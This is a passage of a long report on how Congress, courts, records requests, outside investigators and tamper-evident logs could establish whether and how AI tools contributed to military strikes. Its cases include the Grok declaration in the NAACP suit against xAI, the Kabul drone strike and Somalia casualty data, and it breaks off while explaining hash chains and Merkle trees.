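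Withholding money can work faster. Myers (2026), in *A Democratic Congress could derail major Pentagon plans*, expects funding fights to put some of the Pentagon's favoured projects at risk, including its new Autonomous Warfare Command. Congress can also withhold money until it receives a particular record. In December 2025, with Republicans in control of both chambers, the annual defence bill held back a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the armed services committees unedited video of its strikes on suspected drug boats. Less than two weeks after the bill's text came out, Hegseth agreed to show members of both committees the video of the most disputed strike, though he refused to release the full video to the public. There was also a public outcry at the time, so the threat to his travel budget may not have been what persuaded him.

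## The case for courts and disclosure laws

A federal judge has to rule on any case properly brought, including one about a subject that committee chairmen would rather avoid. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can use discovery to demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. A witness who lies commits perjury, and a judge can punish one who refuses to answer. A president can dismiss an inspector general but not a federal judge.

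A plaintiff has to show even less under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request a record without a particular reason and sue if the agency refuses or fails to answer. The agency then has to justify what it withholds, usually item by item, and the judge may read the documents in private. Carl Stern got the COINTELPRO papers this way. Hina Shamsi, who directs national security work at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told senators in *Statement of Hina Shamsi* (2022) that the ACLU and The New York Times had needed several lawsuits to get even redacted versions of the Obama and Trump administrations' rules for using lethal force.

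Most suits over secret programmes, however, end before the judge considers the evidence. The government can argue that the plaintiff has no right to sue, that the matter is not for courts to decide, or that the evidence is too secret to use. If someone requests records, it can refuse to say whether any exist.

### Standing

A person who sues in a federal court must have *standing*, meaning an injury of their own that the defendant caused and that a ruling could remedy. In 2008 Congress let the NSA intercept foreigners' communications inside the United States without a separate court order for each target. Amnesty International's American branch sued the same day, along with lawyers and journalists who often spoke to the kind of people the NSA would want to monitor. Some had begun flying abroad for conversations they were now afraid to have by phone.

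The Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a feared injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on a chain of guesses. The NSA would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the conversation, and catch the plaintiffs' side of it. The plaintiffs could not show that all this would happen because the relevant facts were secret.

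A little over three months later, The Guardian published the Verizon order that Snowden had leaked. The order covered the Verizon division that supplied the ACLU's phone service, and the ACLU sued within a week. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), an appeals court in New York held that the ACLU had standing, because the government had evidently collected its records, and that the law that officials relied on did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. Congress voted to end the bulk collection less than a month later. Few American lawsuits have done more to control a secret programme, but the ACLU could not have brought this one without a leaked document.

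### Political questions

Under the *political question doctrine*, judges leave certain decisions to Congress and the president even when someone has clearly suffered harm. In 2010 newspapers reported that Anwar al-Awlaki, an American propagandist killed by a drone a year later, was on government kill lists. His father sued to stop the killing, but Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010). He held that the father could not sue for an adult son who had shown no wish to go to court, and that the choice of military targets abroad belonged to Congress and the president. Bates called his conclusion "somewhat unsettling" and noted that the government needed a judge's approval to listen to al-Awlaki's phone calls but apparently not to kill him.

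After al-Awlaki's death, the family sued for damages. The strikes had also killed two other Americans: Samir Khan, who was travelling with al-Awlaki, and al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, who died in a drone strike two weeks later. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer refused to treat the killing of citizens as a purely political question. She still dismissed the case, because no statute let the family claim damages from the officials responsible and she would not create such a remedy herself. She also held that the deaths of Khan and Abdulrahman did not violate the Constitution, since officials had not meant to kill them. That reasoning would be a serious obstacle for victims of a software error, since often nobody meant to kill them.

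Lawsuits by foreigners have also failed. In August 2012 an American strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed Salem bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who preached against al-Qaeda, and his young relative Waleed, a policeman. The family sued, asking only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed *Jaber v. United States* (2017) as a political question. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but in a separate opinion she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the executive if judges would not.

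### State secrets and the kill list

The *state secrets privilege* lets the US government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security, even if the plaintiff cannot win without it. The Supreme Court recognised it in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The widows of three civilians killed in a B-29 bomber crash had asked for the accident report. The Air Force objected that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the justices accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

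The state secrets privilege can cover even widely known facts. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government block testimony from two former CIA contractors about a secret prison in Poland, although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison existed. If a plaintiff called a Palantir engineer as a witness, the government would probably assert the privilege again.

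Bilal Abdul Kareem's lawsuit ran into most of these obstacles. Kareem, an American journalist who reported from rebel-held Syria, survived five air strikes in the summer of 2016 and concluded that his own government had put him on a kill list. He sued in 2017 together with Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom a SKYNET slide had labelled a member of al-Qaeda. Judge Collyer dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018. Zaidan had a leaked NSA document with his name on it, which was more evidence than almost anyone else could produce, but she considered it speculation that SKYNET's results had put him on a kill list.

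She let Kareem's case continue because the Constitution entitles a citizen to some kind of legal process before the government kills him. The government then invoked the state secrets privilege over whether he was on any list, and in 2019 she dismissed his case too. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2021), the appeals court in Washington held that he lacked standing, and it did not rule on secrecy. Several armed forces had been bombing that part of Syria, and the judges found that he had not alleged enough to make it plausible that American forces had fired at him, or that anyone had aimed at him in particular. The list might have proved that he was a target, but he needed standing before he could ask for it.

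### Neither confirm nor deny

People who request records don't need to show an injury, but an agency can refuse to say whether it has any. Lawyers call this a *Glomar response*, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine and then would not discuss. The CIA gave the same answer when the ACLU asked for records on drone strikes, Common Dreams (2010) reported.

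By the time the dispute reached the appeals court, President Obama had discussed drone strikes in public, and his adviser John Brennan had given a speech defending them. Judge Merrick Garland wrote in *ACLU v. CIA* (2013) that it was "neither logical nor plausible" for the CIA to keep treating its interest in the subject as a secret. The ACLU gained little from winning, because although the CIA now had to admit that it held records on drone strikes, the same court let it withhold them in 2016.

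The New York Times and the ACLU got further with the legal memo on killing al-Awlaki. A trial judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled against them in January 2013, though she complained of the "Alice-in-Wonderland" nature of her position. Weeks later a summary of the government's reasoning leaked, and the Justice Department then released it. In *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), appeals judges in New York held that the government could not keep its legal analysis secret after officials had repeatedly assured the public that such killings were lawful. The memo was published that June, without the intelligence about al-Awlaki. Senators on the Intelligence Committee had first read the main opinions sixteen months earlier.

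This route has two limits that matter for AI. Only official statements count, so the leaked SKYNET slides are of little help to someone who requests NSA records. The statement also has to match the information requested fairly closely. A speech about the legality of strikes can lead a court to order the release of a legal memo, but not the log of a particular strike.

### If software picked the van

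Suppose that an American missile hit the van outside the warehouse, and that the driver's widow sues in Washington. She has certainly suffered an injury, but if she claims that software misread the van and nobody checked properly, she must allege facts that make this plausible before she can demand any documents. She has some missile fragments and an official statement that AI tools "supported the operation". Government lawyers would reply that the statement is just as consistent with a program that only suggested which drone to send. The judge would probably dismiss the case as a political question anyway, as in *Jaber*. If not, the government would claim that the logs and rankings she needs are state secrets.

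Someone who is still alive and fears the software has even less evidence. Kareem could at least describe five explosions, but a man does not notice when his phone moves from fortieth to second in a ranking.

Victims can also learn of the software's role too late to sue. American law generally gives people six years to sue the federal government. Barakat lost his arm in October 2019, and the software's part in the raid became public only in March 2026, so he would have missed the deadline unless a judge agreed to count the six years from a later date. He had little chance anyway, because the main law on injury claims against the government excludes claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat.

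### Judges in Israel, Britain and Germany

Israel's Supreme Court lets organisations sue over government policies that have not harmed them directly, and it has ruled that it can review targeted killing. In *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), the court set conditions for attacking civilians who take a direct part in hostilities. The army must have thoroughly verified information about who they are and what they do, and must arrest them instead if it can. After a strike, an independent investigation must examine the circumstances of the attack and how precisely the army identified the target.

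An honest investigation on those terms would answer the third of the four questions, what checks people made, but the judges left the government to organise it. The government took until 2008 to appoint a commission to examine a 2002 air strike on the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh that killed more than a dozen civilians. In 2011 the commission blamed faulty intelligence and found no grounds for prosecution. If B. spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, as he says, it is hard to see how the army met Barak's standard of verification. No investigation of a strike on someone Lavender marked appears to have become public.

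Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, can avoid the problem of standing by assuming that a complainant's allegations are true, deciding in public whether such conduct would be lawful, and then examining the real facts in a closed hearing. After Snowden's leaks, several rights groups complained that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was receiving data collected by the NSA. In February 2015 the tribunal ruled that the arrangement had been unlawful because its safeguards were secret. It was the tribunal's first ruling against an intelligence agency in its fifteen years. But the government had disclosed a short summary of the safeguards during the case, and the tribunal held that this disclosure had made the practice lawful from then on.

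A few months later the tribunal told Amnesty International that GCHQ had intercepted its messages and kept them for longer than GCHQ's own rules allowed. Amnesty's American branch had lost in the U.S. Supreme Court two years earlier because it could not prove that its messages were being intercepted. A tribunal with the same procedure could hear the widow's case. It would assume that a program had picked the van, decide what checks the law required, and read the logs in private.

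The Jaber family also sued in Germany, because signals for American drone flights pass through a relay station at Ramstein, a US air base there. A court in Münster ruled in 2019 that the German government must do more to establish whether the strikes were lawful, but a higher court reversed that ruling in 2020. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint in July 2025. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only if the case has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious danger of systematic violations of international law. The judges found no such danger, partly because they considered the American view of who may be targeted defensible.

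The word "systematic" could help a plaintiff in a case about AI. One officer's mistake about one van would not meet the test, but a flaw in a widely used model might. The plaintiff would still need evidence of the flaw.

### Grok in a pollution suit

The most detailed official statement about a named AI model in the Iran war came from a lawsuit about air pollution. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits the Clean Air Act requires. The turbines power data centres that run xAI's chatbot, Grok. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) reported that on 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that the military needed the data centre. The department filed a sworn statement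 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, with its motion.

Stanley wrote that the department relies on a version called the Grok Gov Model. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "deployed in Maven Smart Systems (MSS)" for missions "including targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". His example of the model's use, which made the news, was that "MSS frontier workflows enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours (The Debrief, 2026). He credited the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model".

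The official in charge of the department's AI has confirmed under oath that Grok runs inside Maven and supports targeting in some way. In March, when Senator Kelly asked whether AI was assisting in targeting decisions, Major General Marks had offered him a classified briefing.

The statement is much weaker evidence that Grok was used in 2,000 strikes. Stanley credited the strikes to "MSS frontier workflows", and "frontier" usually refers to the most capable general-purpose models, of which Grok is only one. He also said that four proprietary models could support national security work. AFP reported in *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026) that the government acknowledged in March that Anthropic's Claude was still in use for the war. The workflows may have used Grok, Claude or both.

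Stanley appears to have used the total for the whole American campaign in its first four days to illustrate what Grok could do. Less than 100 hours into the war, Admiral Cooper announced that American forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions, as Israel National News and Rudaw reported. Unless Grok contributed to every one of those strikes, the figure does not measure its contribution.

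Stanley also left out most of what an investigator would want to know. He did not explain how operators used Grok in combat, as Terrill pointed out. He gave no dates for its deployment, according to Middle East Eye's *US used Musk's Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026), and identified none of the targets, according to Common Dreams. He wrote that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or about 1.5 billion words. That figure shows heavy use of language models, but it does not separate targeting from other work, such as summarising logistics reports.

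Some reports went well beyond the filing. eWeek titled its article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, and The Debrief wrote that Grok had "fired" thousands of missiles. Nothing in the quoted passages suggests that Grok directed or fired anything. The passages answer the first of the four questions for the campaign as a whole, and the second only vaguely. They include nothing about what checks people made or whether Grok changed what was struck.

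The government also volunteered this information. The NAACP had sued about turbines, and no judge had ordered anyone to reveal how the military uses Grok. Stanley wanted to show that the country needed the data centre, which gave him a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. A month earlier, when asking Congress for money, he had credited Maven and its companion data platform with 13,000 targets and had not mentioned Grok. Both statements can be true, since Grok is part of Maven, but he praised a different product each time.

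xAI later made the claim more strongly. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes its October brief to an appeals court, according to which the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The brief cites declarations already filed in the case, so it adds little independent evidence.

The Justice Department has not yet stopped the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the suit but held that it could not end the case on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports. xAI's own motion to dismiss also failed,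 according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*.

If the NAACP's request for an injunction goes to a hearing, its lawyers will have good reason to ask how much the military really depends on these turbines, and perhaps to question Stanley about it. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege over details of a subject it raised itself. The declaration may also help people who request records. After *ACLU v. CIA*, the Pentagon would find it hard to refuse to confirm or deny that it uses Grok in targeting, because its AI chief has sworn in a public filing that it does.

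### Suits for records about AI

Nobody appears to be suing for records of how the American military used AI in particular strikes. The closest case is probably the ACLU's suit against the NSA and the Defense Department, filed in April 2024, though it mainly concerns Americans' privacy. The records it seeks include the NSA's AI roadmaps and a "Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence" from October 2022 (FedScoop, *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*). The ACLU (2024) listed the case as ongoing in May 2024.

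The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation, sued the Pentagon in September 2026 for records of Hegseth's and other senior officials' own use of generative AI, mainly to find out whether they have exposed classified information. It had requested the records on 31 July and received nothing, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026). In November The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation filed two suits against the Pentagon, one over the number of American casualties in the Iran war and the other over a list of journalists whom Central Command allegedly ignores. The Pentagon had stopped answering The Intercept's requests about the war, according to Valdez's *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally and Blacklist* (2026). If the Pentagon will not release figures on its own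 dead and wounded without a lawsuit, it is unlikely to release targeting logs on request.

The ACLU's case suggests a better request, for the inspector general's classified evaluation of Maven from February 2026, which has almost the same title as the evaluation the ACLU asked for. The Maven evaluation's title is public, so officials cannot plausibly refuse to confirm that it exists. They would surely withhold most of the text, and might argue that Project Maven's exemption from records requests covers all of it, but they would have to defend that position to a judge. Azmat Khan of The New York Times used requests and lawsuits to get more than 1,300 of the military's assessments of civilian harm, a kind of document she already knew existed.

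## The case for outside investigators

Even if every document about an air strike stays classified, the strike leaves a crater, metal fragments, damage visible in satellite images, video on bystanders' phones, witnesses and graves. The government that ordered the strike controls very little of this evidence, so journalists, human rights groups and casualty monitors such as Airwars can check an official account without anyone's permission. Unlike a senator, they may also publish everything they find.

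### How an investigation works

Investigators first have to work out where a strike happened. If a video shows smoke rising behind a minaret, they search satellite images for the one location where the minaret, roofs and road junction all match. Shadows in the video give a rough time of day, and satellite images from before and after the strike narrow down the date. This step still depends partly on governments, because American law lets officials restrict what licensed satellite companies photograph and sell.

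Next, they work out which weapon hit the place and who fired it. The size of a crater indicates roughly how much explosive the weapon carried, and fragments sometimes have a manufacturer's code. The United States denied one strike in Iran, but weapons experts told BBC Verify that the weapon was probably a Precision Strike Missile, which is American-made and which Israel is not known to have (*Thousands killed in US-Israeli war on Iran*).

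Investigators then count the dead, using relatives' accounts, hospital lists, death records and obituaries on social media. When sources disagree, careful monitors publish a range. Airwars, for example, has a record of alleged American strikes at and around a wedding in Bandar-e Kuhestak, Iran, on 1 September 2026. It lists five dead (three women and two children) and between 67 and 74 injured. According to the record, a telecommunications tower stood about 400 feet from the celebration. The tower may have been the target. The record includes the place, type of strike, casualties and suspected attacker, but an outsider could not add what software, if any, was used.

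Finally, investigators compare their findings with the official account. Amnesty International did this for three incidents in the Iran war, using satellite images, 60 verified videos and the public statements of the American, Israeli and Iranian authorities.

### Counting drone strikes in Pakistan

In June 2011 John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that American strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in almost a year. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had been compiling a record of every reported CIA strike in Pakistan from press reports and local researchers. Within three weeks it published a list of ten strikes from that period that appeared to have killed at least 45 civilians.

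Brennan and the Bureau may have disagreed about who counted as a civilian rather than how many people had died. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the administration counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence cleared them after their deaths. This rule could also explain part of the gap between the government's highest estimate of civilian deaths outside war zones, 116, and the Bureau's lowest, 380.

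Governments do sometimes acknowledge much higher numbers. In an August 2026 report required by Congress, the Pentagon acknowledged that the military had killed more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had documented the Yemen campaign strike by strike, which may have made the deaths harder to ignore, but the military has not said what persuaded it to acknowledge them.

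### The white car in Kabul

In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The military said the strike had hit a car carrying a bomb, and cited a large second explosion as proof.

Reporters from The New York Times visited the courtyard and traced the movements of the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. They obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him and his colleagues filling containers with water and loading them into the car. Weapons experts who studied pictures of the courtyard found damage consistent with one missile, but no collapsed walls or other signs of a second large blast. The paper published its reconstruction on 10 September. A week later the military admitted the strike was a mistake.

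The reporters had shown that the crew was wrong about the containers, but they could not see what the crew had seen, because the military had the drone's video and the crew's messages. Airwars quotes the military's later inquiry, which found that the video "obscured the [ID] of civilians", partly because of trees and an overhang in the courtyard.

Kabul was also an unusually easy place to investigate. Reporters were already in the city, the world was watching the American withdrawal, and the aid group's office had a working camera.

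### Khan's visits to strike sites

Azmat Khan combined the two kinds of evidence on a much larger scale. She obtained more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018, which often described what analysts believed they were bombing. She and her colleagues at The New York Times analysed these records together and visited more than 100 places where civilians had been killed or injured, including some in Afghanistan.

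In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they believed were Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria, and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later accepted that up to 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering from the fighting, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

The military's assessments attributed only 4 per cent of the cases to mistaken identity. At the sites Khan visited, mistaken identity was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents and accounted for almost a third of the casualties. The military's methods may help explain the difference. Across all these assessments, its investigators visited a site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. They mostly watched the video again, and an analyst who mistakes a family for fighters on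 a screen may well repeat the mistake. A second look did sometimes help. In Ramadi in November 2015, analysts saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object", which a later review identified as a child.

None of the assessments Khan obtained recorded a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. But she had both the villagers' accounts and the analysts' reasoning, so she could often tell what people had checked and why the check had failed. Without the military's documents, she would have known only that it had failed.

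Her cases also show that people can misidentify civilians without AI. Project Maven's algorithms reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting as relayed by Shabibi, so nearly all of the mistakes in her cases happened without them. Khan told Responsible Statecraft, for *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase 'precision strikes' absurd* (2026), that she had seen the same problems "over and over" in Iran, and that misidentified civilians were among the biggest. She may well be right, but those misidentifications do not by themselves show that software was to blame.

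### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Airwars and The Independent have come closest to linking a named victim to AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. An American missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar identified the remains.

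Ordinary investigative work established most of this. Most sources told Airwars that al-Rawi did not belong to an armed group, though one listed him among the "martyrs" of a militia. In December 2024 the military accepted that its strikes that night had probably killed two civilians, but did not make clear whether they died in Iraq or Syria. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) recounts how Airwars then found al-Rawi's family online and obtained an American general's letter of condolence, which named him. The letter is strong evidence that he died in an American strike and that the military considers his death a mistake.

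Neither the car nor the letter contained any evidence of AI. For that, the investigators relied on Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, who told Bloomberg later that February, "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The interview linked the software to that night's 85 targets, but Moore did not go through them individually. Concluding that AI helped to kill al-Rawi requires assuming that the car was among those targets and that the software had detected it. Central Command would not confirm this and eventually said only that it had "no way of knowing".

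Even if both assumptions are correct, the software may not have made a mistake. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and the missile would still have killed him if an analyst had picked the same car without the software. Any error may have been in the estimate of who was nearby, although Central Command told The Independent that it had found no errors in that estimate or in the analysts' vetting.

Airwars was careful at first, putting a question mark in its headline and writing that the investigation "appeared to identify" the first such death. Two days later, The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military 'using AI' in Iran war* (2026) called al-Rawi the first known civilian killed in an American strike "acknowledged to have been assisted by AI". Prospect then wrote that Airwars had "confirmed" that the strike used AI targeting, though Airwars had not.

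### Somalia before and after Maven

Many strikes studied together may reveal more than a single strike does. Shabibi compared civilian harm from alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Project Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed from 25 to 79.

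Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to just over one in five, but the first period had so few strikes that the difference could easily be due to chance.

Another likely cause is that President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before the software arrived, which loosened the rules for strikes. The special operators also disconnected the algorithms for a time, so the "after" period includes strikes made without them. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that drawing firm conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. Still, his figures count against the claim that the software made strikes safer for civilians, because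 they contain no sign that it did.

### Inferring AI from the pace of bombing

Many people inferred from the pace of the bombing in Iran that AI was choosing the targets. Klare notes that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the American campaign over 38 days, and The Jerusalem Post reported about 4,000 in the Israeli one. The total was some 17,000 in about 40 days.

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) estimated that the United States and Israel hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours, more than the American-led coalition against Islamic State hit in its first six months. Israel averaged about 478 targets a day early in the Gaza war, and the American campaign in Yemen in 2025 averaged about 20. Before October 2023, air forces rarely declared more than 250 in a day. Airwars concluded that AI was "likely feeding into U.S. target banks".

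Someone has to find and check a target before an aircraft can bomb it, and people do this slowly. According to Rudaw, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that preparing a thousand targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, and that one person could now do it in about two weeks. By that account, software has made each analyst roughly 600 to 1,200 times as productive. Sankar's company sells the software, so he may be overstating its effect, but even a tenth of that improvement would allow a much faster campaign.

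The numbers are less reliable than they look, because "target" has no agreed meaning. The Jerusalem Post reported that Israel's 4,000 targets had about 6,700 components, such as separate buildings on one base, and that its aircraft attacked them about 10,800 times. Pentagon officials had earlier said that the two countries struck more than 15,000 targets by the fourteenth day. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* estimated that more than half of these were Israeli, which would be almost twice Israel's later total for the whole war. Someone was probably counting attacks or components as targets. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* independently documented 12,798 attacks by the two countries from 177 sources, but HRANA does not claim that its count is complete.

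A fast campaign also does not need AI to pick the targets. CSIS points out that American forces struck over 1,000 targets on the first day from a list that Central Command had built over years. The pace rose again in the second week because Iran's air defences had collapsed, so aircraft could fly almost anywhere and drop cheap, plentiful bombs instead of scarce missiles. Chomsky reports in *Operation Epic Fury* that the United States flew more than 10,200 sorties in all. In 2006, long before Gospel or Maven, the Israeli air force attacked about 7,000 targets in Lebanon in 34 days, or about 200 a day. The American average in Iran was about 340 a day, from a much larger air force.

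Figures from later in the war also suggest that software did not set the pace. Rudaw relays a report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models. Yet American forces settled at 300 to 500 a day after the tenth day and averaged 273 in the last two weeks, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). CSIS attributes the slowdown to tired crews, aircraft that needed maintenance, and an original target list that had run out. If so, the limit was mostly aircraft and worthwhile targets.

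AI may still have made a big difference. Without it, analysts might have found only 50 new targets a day once the old list ran out. The last weeks of the war are therefore better evidence than the first day, but anyone using them would need to know how many of the later targets were new and how analysts found them.

AI can also speed up a campaign without selecting targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations forces, credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Faster warnings can help crews avoid missiles, which lets them fly more missions.

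The argument from pace was reasonable in early March, when officials had said little. But it applies only to the first of the four questions, which Admiral Cooper and Cameron Stanley have since answered. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) was right to call it unclear "exactly how and to what extent" the tools were being used.

### Chips in Russian drones

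Outside evidence matters even more in a country like Russia, where the state jails reporters and no court will order the army to release anything. But Russian drones crash in Ukraine, where engineers can take them apart.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian attack drone called the V2U. Its computer was a Chinese board built around a Jetson Orin, a processor that the American company Nvidia designed to run AI in robots and cameras. The drone had only one satellite navigation module, which suggested to the Ukrainians that it might navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the ground. They also said it could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian engineers had earlier found an older Jetson processor in the Lancet, another Russian attack drone.

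A chip like this shows that a drone can run computer vision on board, but not what the program did with the camera's pictures. It may have steered the drone across the countryside, kept it pointed at a tank that a pilot had already chosen, or picked the tank itself. To find out, engineers would have to recover the software, which may be encrypted or burnt, and test it on images of tanks, tractors and buses. Ukraine also has a reason to stress the danger, since it wants Western governments to stop such chips from reaching Russia. But other laboratories can examine the same hardware, so Ukraine's claims are easier to check than an anonymous officer's claims about Lavender.

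Decision-support software leaves no trace at the site of a strike, because it runs at a headquarters. Airwars explains the targeting process with a fictional strike in which software gives a man called Christo a risk score of seven out of ten. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and skips part of it. An investigator who reached the site the next morning could identify the missile and the dead, but would find no evidence of the score or of how little time the analyst had.

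Chatham House writes that both sides in Ukraine use AI to select targets. Much of what is known about Ukraine's use comes from its officials, who discuss it openly. A deputy defence minister, for example, said that AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front every month. If Russian officers at a headquarters planned a strike, the evidence of what a program recommended would be on a server that only the armed forces, and perhaps the company that built the software, could read.

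## The case for tamper-evident records and for suppliers as witnesses

If the only evidence of what a program recommended is on a military server, one remedy is to make the server's records reliable. Supporters, mostly computer scientists and arms control researchers, want targeting software to record each step as it happens, in a form that nobody can later edit without detection. An inspector general, a committee or a judge could then request specific records. The companies that build the software might also help, since they know how it works and their employees have sometimes objected to how armies use it.

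### What a useful record contains

If the force that hit the van outside the warehouse had kept a full record of the strike, that record would need to include roughly the following.

| Entry | In the case of the van | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release of the detector and of the ranking program | Whether AI was used, and at which step |
| Data shown | The video frames, map and translated phone call on the analyst's screen | What people could have checked |
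| Recommendation | The van's move from fortieth place to second, with the time | At which step AI was used, and whether it made a difference |
| Time spent on review | File opened at 02:14:05 and closed at 02:15:35 | What checking people did |
| Operator's action | Accepted, without opening the second camera | What checking people did |
| Approval | Codes for the officer who approved the strike and the lawyer who advised | Who must answer for it |
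| Other evidence | The informant's tip, with its time of arrival | Whether AI made a difference |

The file on the van should also point to older files. If a language model translated the phone call a month earlier, an inspector must be able to trace the missile back to that translation. The log should include rejected recommendations too. An analyst who spent ninety seconds on each of 100 detections and rejected 40 was presumably checking something, but one who accepted all 100 may not have been.

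The model version matters because suppliers keep replacing their models, and a newer one may rank the same van differently. With the old version and the stored data, an inspector could rerun the program without the mistranslated call and see whether the van still came second. The result would show how the ranking depended on the call, but not what the officer would have done with a different ranking.

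Some designs for military software already include features like these. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant that watches the perimeter of a camp, highlights the paths of approaching objects, and shows the user which features raised the threat assessment, such as the objects' number and speed. The paper bases traceability on these explanations, on logging, and on making the user interact with the system. But the user can bypass the assistant and decide at once, for example after a radio call from a scout. Unless somebody logs the call, the record of that decision will lack the main reason for it.

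The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs much of Project Maven, has taken a smaller step. Its then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in 2025 that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If the label stays attached when a product goes into a target file, it would show that someone used AI before the strike, but not how long anyone looked at the product. It is also unclear whether the people who later assess civilian harm ever see the label.

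### Chains, trees and seals

A force that keeps a record can also change it. Cryptographers deal with this problem with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash (64 characters in one common standard). Changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different hash. There is no publicly known practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to work back from the hash to the file.

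In a *hash chain*, the software computes each new hash from the new record and the previous hash together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces end to end. If an officer edits record 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. Someone outside the force who kept only the latest hash could detect the edit by recomputing the chain. If no outsider had kept a hash, the force could rebuild the chain to match the edited record, so a chain held only by the force is weak evidence that its records are unaltered.

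Chains are awkward for checking a single strike, because the inspector has to recompute everything that came after it. A *Merkle tree*, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

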